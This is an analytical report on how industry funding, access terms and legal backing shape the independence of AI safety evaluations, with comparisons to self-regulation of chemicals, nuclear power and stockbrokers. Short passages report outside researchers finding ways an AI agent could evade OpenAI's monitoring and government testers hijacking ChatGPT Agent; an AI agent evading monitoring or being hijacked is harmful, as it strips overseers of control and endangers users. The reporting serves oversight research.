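Even in medicine, researchers know less about how funding affects laboratory science than about how it affects clinical trials, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. AI safety research is arguably more like laboratory science, since much of it is exploratory and has no standard outcome to compare.

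The closest recent evidence is about social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the prominent papers it examined had discernible ties to industry, often undisclosed. Papers with these ties also concentrated on different topics from papers without them. The paper treats its count as a lower limit, because ties can leave no public trace.

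Undisclosed company ties are also a problem in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a 2024 policy proposal did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. Readers might have weighed the advice differently if they had known.

No study appears to have measured how much company funding changes the conclusions of AI safety research. A researcher could do so by collecting many evaluations of the same models, hiding the names of their authors and funders, and asking independent readers to grade how reassuring each one is. If the company-funded evaluations were consistently more reassuring, differences in the models' safety couldn't be the reason, because all the evaluations would cover the same models.

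### Four ways of working together

Researchers who test only public products need little from a company beyond a safe harbour. Those who want money or deeper access have several options. The table compares the usual terms of each option, though individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund grant | AI companies and charitable donors | The fund, through calls for proposals | The researcher, under the grant's terms | The fund |
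| Government testing agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access it gets | The institute, without confidential details | The company or the government |
| Company fellowship | The company | The fellow and a company mentor | Usually the fellow and mentor together | The company |
| METR's work inside a company | Donors, while the company supplies computing | METR, within an agreed scope | METR, often after company review | The company |

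The AI Safety Fund makes a researcher less dependent on any single company. It suits a biologist who wants to test what information models can provide about viruses, because all the companies want the results. It would be a poor source of money for someone investigating whether members of the Frontier Model Forum keep their promises, because the Forum represents those companies.

Government institutes have safer funding and can handle secret information. Their agreements with companies are voluntary, but the access can be valuable. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that the US and UK institutes had been among the outside testers of early versions of its o3 model. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The Center's experts combined them with a way of hijacking the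 agent and took control in about half their attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could then have impersonated the user on other websites.

That is good evidence that government testers find problems a company has missed, though OpenAI chose which example to publicise. Governments also buy AI and want their national companies to succeed, and they can replace an institute's leaders. An institute that is independent of OpenAI can therefore still feel pressure to call an American model safe.

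Company fellowships are better for training researchers than for scrutinizing the company. A young researcher gets a salary, large models to work on and an experienced mentor, which may be the quickest way to learn the field. But a fellow who hopes to be hired afterwards has a reason not to embarrass the company. This matters much more when she is judging whether the company's existing method for detecting deception works than when she is developing a better one.

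### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The most closely watched arrangement puts outside evaluators in a company's offices. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI hosted one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The two researchers examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several ways an agent could avoid it.

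The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms under which two outside researchers worked. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

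METR had some financial protection because it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies. The summary was also unflattering to OpenAI, despite the company's power over the text. But because OpenAI had that power, readers couldn't know how much criticism was missing.

The terms of such work varied a great deal during 2026, even for the same evaluator.

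| Work | Company's power over the public text | What readers can learn about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, February to March | No veto over the report, but each could withhold its own non-public information or leave | METR flagged redactions it thought highly relevant |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR reported that the review changed no conclusions |
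| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the June post only for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on such information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

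METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. This may be ordinary editorial caution, but an evaluator that didn't need future access might have left out fewer claims.

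A company could also leave METR's exercise without the public finding out. Suppose five companies take part and their monitoring systems catch 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 30% of planted misbehaviour, an average of 72%. If the last company quietly withdraws, the average in the published report rises to 82.5%, although no company's monitoring has improved. Readers would then overestimate how well the industry catches misbehaviour, even if the evaluator reported every remaining result honestly.

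### The assessors who arrived in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sam Altman had made a stronger promise in September, when he offered evaluators "employee-like access".

The new access falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

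Informal conversations matter because official documents describe how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how people use it. An engineer might mention over lunch, for example, that her team switches off a monitor whenever it slows down an experiment. Apollo could not publish this on her word alone. It would need formal confirmation from OpenAI or other evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

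The four assessors also do different jobs. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public only weak evidence of their safety.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, a fair concern when METR works with several of them. Supervised devices and confidentiality agreements address that concern. But if an assessor has already agreed to keep secrets, preventing leaks does not seem to require OpenAI to choose which employees the assessor may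 interview.

### Contract terms that protect independence

Evaluators can protect themselves by writing down what they will measure before they see any results. Medicine offers evidence for this. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart and lung trials with US government funding from before and after 2000, around when researchers began registering their main outcomes in advance. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). Other things changed over those years, and the comparison didn't test the effect of industry funding, but registration makes it much harder to pick out favorable results afterward. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests registration for technology research too, partly because it would show how many studies companies start and never publish.

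The plan for an AI evaluation might state how the evaluator will count cheating, how many attempts the model gets, and what result would cause concern. Evaluators should still be able to add tests when they find something unexpected, as long as they label those tests as additions.

The right to publish without company approval is just as important. In 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 industry-sponsored clinical trials in Denmark and found limits on publication in 40. In half of the 44, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. The study did not measure how much these clauses changed the results. A workable contract could give an AI company two weeks to point out trade secrets or exploitable flaws. An independent lawyer could settle disputes, and the published report would state how much was removed and whether that affected the conclusions.

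The Cochrane review supports separate funding, though it measured only an association. Free computing should be treated like money, because an evaluator that would have to close without it depends on companies much as one funded by their grants does. Companies could pay into a common fund for several years at a time, with no say over which evaluators receive the money.

Researchers' independence is limited if the company controls the questions and the data. For a set of studies on the 2020 US election, Meta worked with 17 academics who took no money from it, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over their papers. Meta employees still handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, an academic invited to observe the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers showed in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its news feed during the experiments,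 which may have made the ordinary feed look better than it normally would. AI evaluators could guard against similar problems by running tests themselves and requiring the company to report any change to the model or its safeguards.

Two further terms are supported mostly by reasoning, and neither has been properly tested in AI. A company that withdraws early should have to let the evaluator announce it, which would remove the advantage of leaving quietly. Evaluators should also be able to interview any employee in private, and those employees should be protected from retaliation. Researchers could test this second term by comparing what evaluators learn from staff chosen by the company with what they learn from staff chosen at random.

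A company may deny access to an evaluator who insists on all these terms and invite a less demanding one instead. METR and other evaluators could make this harder by publishing the same minimum terms and reporting which companies accept them. A company could still refuse, but it would then have to explain why it had rejected terms that a rival had accepted.

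## When self-regulation has worked, and what legal backing adds

Like AI companies, US chemical makers, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have all tried writing and policing their own safety rules, with very different results. Self-regulation worked best where someone other than the company did the inspecting, and where a company that ignored the inspectors could lose something it needed, such as its insurance or its right to trade. Laws can provide both inspectors from outside the company and penalties of this kind, but so far the laws on frontier AI mostly hold companies to promises they write themselves.

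### Chemicals

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

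The codes specified practices rather than results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. Ten years later, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories have to file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's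 emissions from its size and line of business, and counted a facility as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared members with non-members directly, but not when they compared each company with its own record. The second method, however, can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that membership slowed improvement.

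The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members of Responsible Care continued at their old pace, so the fall in members' emissions doesn't by itself show that the programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that it may have helped mainly by turning public attention to the companies outside it.

The results may partly reflect more honest emissions reporting by members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions are also a poor guide to how well a company prevents rare disasters, which is the part of Responsible Care that most resembles AI safety.

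Dirty companies had a good reason to join, because the public could see that a company was a member but not how it behaved. The trade association was mainly worried about the industry's reputation, which it could protect by changing public opinion without cutting emissions.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King writes that the industry later replaced the programme's leaders, brought in outside inspectors and designed penalties for members that broke the rules. His later research suggested that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. King is describing the effects of his own study, and he words the claim cautiously, but the apparent improvement followed the move to enforcement, as critics of unenforced codes would expect.

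### Nuclear power

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees treats INPO as a surprising success.

INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. INPO's standards were higher than the legal minimum, but it had no legal authority over the utilities and relied on peer pressure and shared experience.

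However, INPO had the backing of a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can fine their owners or shut the reactors down. NRC inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in them, but they could not keep the reports or base a penalty on them. King and Lenox recount that INPO also twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

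Insurance added to the pressure. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has a low opinion of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, so each has a financial reason to care how the others behave.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Utilities were also unusually easy to organise, because there were few of them and they faced little competition. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival.

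INPO worked well, but the public could not read its reports. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Since the NRC issued about 90 such notices a year, the public missed roughly one in 16. In 1982 the NRC also cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. GAO found no sign that by 1991 the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, but it recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

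### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body funded by US brokers, but it has legal powers that INPO lacks. Under federal law, almost every firm that sells securities to the public must join. FINRA examines these firms, publishes its disciplinary decisions, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals.

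A self-regulator may still fail to use its powers. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police its members. The economists could find the pattern because the prices were public, and the SEC could act because it supervised the self-regulator. The AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such supervisor.

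### Who keeps a promise to self-regulate

These three industries differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences mattered. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) offers a better comparison. It compares many US industrial sites under the same law, the Clean Air Act, from 1993 to 2003, to find when a commitment to self-regulate led a site to comply better.

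Sites were more likely to follow through on their voluntary promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through, which suggests that such promises work worst for the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

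They also found that sites kept their commitments more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that volunteers under threat may only want the threat to go away. So regulators may do better to inspect an industry regularly than to demand a pledge after a scandal, which is roughly how the White House Accord came about.

### How AI compares

The table puts the same questions to the older schemes and to the Accord.

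| Scheme | Who inspects | Who sees the results | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | The trade association | Expulsion in theory, gentle pressure in practice |
| INPO | INPO's own evaluators | The utility, and NRC inspectors on site | Standing among peers, and possibly insurance or a visit from the NRC |
| FINRA | FINRA, with the SEC above it | FINRA and the SEC; the public sees the penalties | A fine, a suspension or a ban |
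| White House Accord | An auditor the company chooses | The company's board | Bad publicity, and perhaps a consumer protection case |

The Accord is stronger than the early version of Responsible Care because it calls for outside auditors, and it now has deadlines that journalists can check. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. A company that misses a deadline would face no penalty.

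AI has some good inspectors already, such as METR. But INPO visited every plant on a regular schedule, while METR needs an invitation.

AI companies also don't share the financial risk that made nuclear utilities watch each other, since none has to pay for another's accident. They also compete much harder than utilities did. Insurers could recreate some of the financial pressure by refusing to cover unaudited developers, but only if developers could not do business uninsured.

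AI companies can also easily stay outside the scheme. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord and still sell AI, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA can no longer sell shares to the public.

The data used to evaluate Responsible Care may be the hardest thing for the AI industry to copy. King and Lenox could expose the program's weakness only because a law made every factory report its emissions, whether or not its owner was a member. They warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody has an equivalent measure of the danger an AI company creates. Standardized reports of serious incidents from every large developer would be a start.

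### Making a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger.

Suppose a company's framework promises three weeks of outside testing before each release, and the company releases a model after one. In 2025 this would have been embarrassing. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue over it, which makes it harder for the company to break its promise quietly. But the company can still withdraw the promise almost as easily as before by rewriting the framework. It has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new text and a justification, so it could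 apparently cut the testing to one week and release the model the following week, before publishing either.

The first evidence on how companies behave under SB 53 is discouraging. Zhu compared revisions from before and after the law took effect, leaving out those that companies had not explained at all. The companies' explanations did not make clear 92 of 153 significant changes (60%) in three earlier revisions and 160 of 239 (67%) in five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but they show no sign of improvement. Because a justification can be honest and still very general, Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

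The law has at least produced new documents. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which commits it to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any significant update. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. By July 2026 the framework was on its fourth version, but Anthropic had removed the first three from its website, so readers could see its description of the changes but could not check it against the originals.

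### Signing a code as a route to compliance

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they meet their general duties under the AI Act, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

This gives companies a practical reason to join a voluntary scheme, which the White House commitments never did. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The AI Office can therefore compare the old and new texts itself and, as Zhu points out, already has everything it needs to measure how much each company leaves out of its explanations.

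### Licensing the auditors

An audit means little if a company can pick a friendly auditor. To address this, the government could license auditors and give companies a reason to hire them. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took this approach. In its early form, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection if a person harmed by the model sued. The risk is that licensed auditors would compete for clients, and the most lenient would get the most work.

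The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House, would go further than SB 53. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would check whether a developer followed the rules and whether its framework was good enough. SB 53 leaves the second judgment to the developer.

Under this draft, a company's precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $20 billion. Its customers and owners would receive most of the benefits, but other people would bear much of the risk. An auditor would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, which nobody knows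 how to do reliably.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

US consumer protection law can make even a voluntary promise almost binding, because the FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. For example, the FTC brought cases against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in a voluntary programme for protecting Europeans' personal data.

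The FTC's 2026 investigation of leading AI companies concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The firm expects the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of a White House task force considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

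The inquiry followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, so it isn't a routine check on whether companies keep their promises. It also does not mean that any company broke the law. But the FTC can use it to obtain internal records that outside researchers have never seen. The FTC would have a strong case if a company had publicly promised a safeguard and its own engineers had written that the safeguard did not exist.

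The possible penalties vary enormously.

| Source of the duty | Status in December 2026 | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal draft on licensed auditors | Discussion draft | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
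| US consumer protection law | FTC investigation | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 for each breach of the order |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The largest European fine would cost it $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. Ignoring an FTC order can also be expensive. Facebook settled a privacy case with the agency in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the terms.

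### The June 2026 order on testing before release

Governments can also put pressure on companies without imposing a clear legal duty. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for examining powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using this system to create a mandatory licence.

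OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described some of the contents based on accounts from people who knew about it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, without clearly defining either phrase. During the review, the company's own staff would have limited access to the model. That would be an advance, because earlier proposals often left out companies' internal use of unreleased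 models. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues from a sequence of events that the system is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

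Conner is right that a request from an official carries more weight when the official has just shut down a competitor's product. The GPT-5.6 delay is good evidence that the government can hold up a release without a licensing law. The export controls are weaker evidence. They followed a specific warning about a jailbreak, and they came before the framework existed, so they could not have been punishment for Anthropic's refusal to join it. Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. A better test would be a company that declined the 30-day review and released its model anyway. If it faced no consequences, the system would be voluntary in practice.

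Secrecy makes this hard to judge and makes favouritism easier. Conner, whose think tank is a critic of the administration, imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some details may need to stay secret, but not the standards and the procedure. Under the June order, outsiders don't know the findings or the rules. INPO also kept its findings about individual plants from the public, but the legal rules that the NRC enforced were public.

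### The case against legal backing

When a company doesn't have to make a promise but can be punished for breaking it, a cautious lawyer will advise promising less. "We will delay the release until outside testers have finished" becomes "we may take outside testing into account". The weaker wording protects the company from the attorney general and the FTC, but the public loses a useful commitment. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document, which can be seen as a sensible way to avoid this problem or as a sign that the worry is justified.

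The evidence doesn't yet show that SB 53 is making companies rush to weaken their promises. In Zhu's small comparison, 78% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them before the law took effect, when the commitments had no legal force, compared with 72% afterwards. A law can also limit this weakening by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, but legislators then have to decide what safe practice is, which SB 53 mostly avoids.

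Compliance costs may burden small developers more than large ones. If an audit and a compliance team cost $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Both SB 53 and the federal draft use revenue thresholds to reduce this burden. The federal draft would count a company as a frontier developer if it has more than $50 million in revenue and trains a sufficiently large model, and as a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeds $500 million.

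Thresholds don't help if customers start to prefer models that the government has reviewed. The June framework seems to exempt open models from review, and their developers told Nolan they feared losing customers to "government-approved" competitors. OpenAI responded to the June order by calling for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, and The Decoder sees both safety concerns and business interests in that response.

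Finally, rules become outdated. The federal draft defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a developer could build a model as capable as today's threshold model with 1/27 of the computing, and the law would not cover it. The draft counts later stages of training as well as the first, so it would catch some models that a simpler limit would miss. A legislature could let an agency adjust the number, but that gives more power to officials whom companies may lobby. As a compromise, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year and leaves the legislature to decide whether to adopt them.
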